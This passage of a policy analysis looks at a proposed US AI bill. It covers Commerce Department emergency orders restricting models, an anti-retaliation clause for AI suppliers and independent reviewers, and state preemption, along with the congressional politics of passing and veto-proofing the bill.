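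Another part of the bill deals with the government shutting down a model. Officials, including the president, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Commerce secretary. The secretary would have to give the basis for the order in writing. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

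That would improve on the verbal evidence Anthropic complained of in June, but it might not have got the company's models back any sooner. The June controls lasted 18 days, while a provisional order could last 45, and courts generally could not review it until the secretary made it final. The bill preserves constitutional challenges to the secretary's powers, but it doesn't clearly preserve a claim that he used them to retaliate. Officials could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as Chinese access to the model.

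Congress had not acted on the bill by the end of November. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill but wants some of its auditing provisions clarified, according to Capitol Releases. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

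The original bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers. California's voluntary scheme might survive that, but Illinois's compulsory audits probably would not. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not released the full text.

The annual defence bill would be the obvious place to limit supply-chain designations. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the 2027 version in late November. Coverage of the talks has focused on chip exports, share buybacks and the military's right to repair its own equipment, and has not mentioned a limit on designations.

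### Would the rules protect biased reviewers?

A clause like this prevents an agency from punishing companies that hire activists to write hostile reports, and an official might object that it forces the government to do business with them. But it doesn't require anyone to believe the reports. Under the fourth point, an agency can ignore a reviewer with a serious conflict of interest or a bad method, and it can ask for a second review.

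A developer that expects to lose a contract could abuse an anti-retaliation clause by commissioning a critical review shortly before the renewal date, then claiming that the agency refused to renew in retaliation. Employees sometimes use whistleblower complaints in the same way. An agency that had already recorded its doubts about the product would have a good defence, but one that kept poor records might renew a mediocre contract to avoid a lawsuit. Legislators who worry about this could require the agency to meet only the ordinary standard of proof. That would make false claims easier to defend against, but it would also make the clause less effective against an official who is careful about what he writes down.

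### Would a government enforce them against itself?

An administration that wants to punish a company is unlikely to investigate itself, and a president can dismiss an inspector general who tries. The clause therefore lets suppliers and reviewers sue on their own. A clear rule also makes these cases easier to win, because government lawyers may have to concede that an official broke it, as they conceded that Hegseth's boycott order had no legal basis.

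A president might be willing to sign such a law. Congress has just passed a comparable bill on building permits, which the House approved on December 1 and sent to Trump, who had strongly supported it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), the bill would let applicants sue if discriminatory government policies delayed or disadvantaged their projects, and would make it harder for agencies to revoke permits granted by an earlier administration. A president may accept limits like these because they will also bind his successors. AI companies could make the same case to Republicans, who may not want a future Democratic administration to penalise a developer for hiring a conservative reviewer.

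Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto. From January they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but an override takes 290 and 67 if every member votes. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave states free to set rules for their own AI purchases, so a state legislature could adopt a version of the draft clause without waiting for the federal government.
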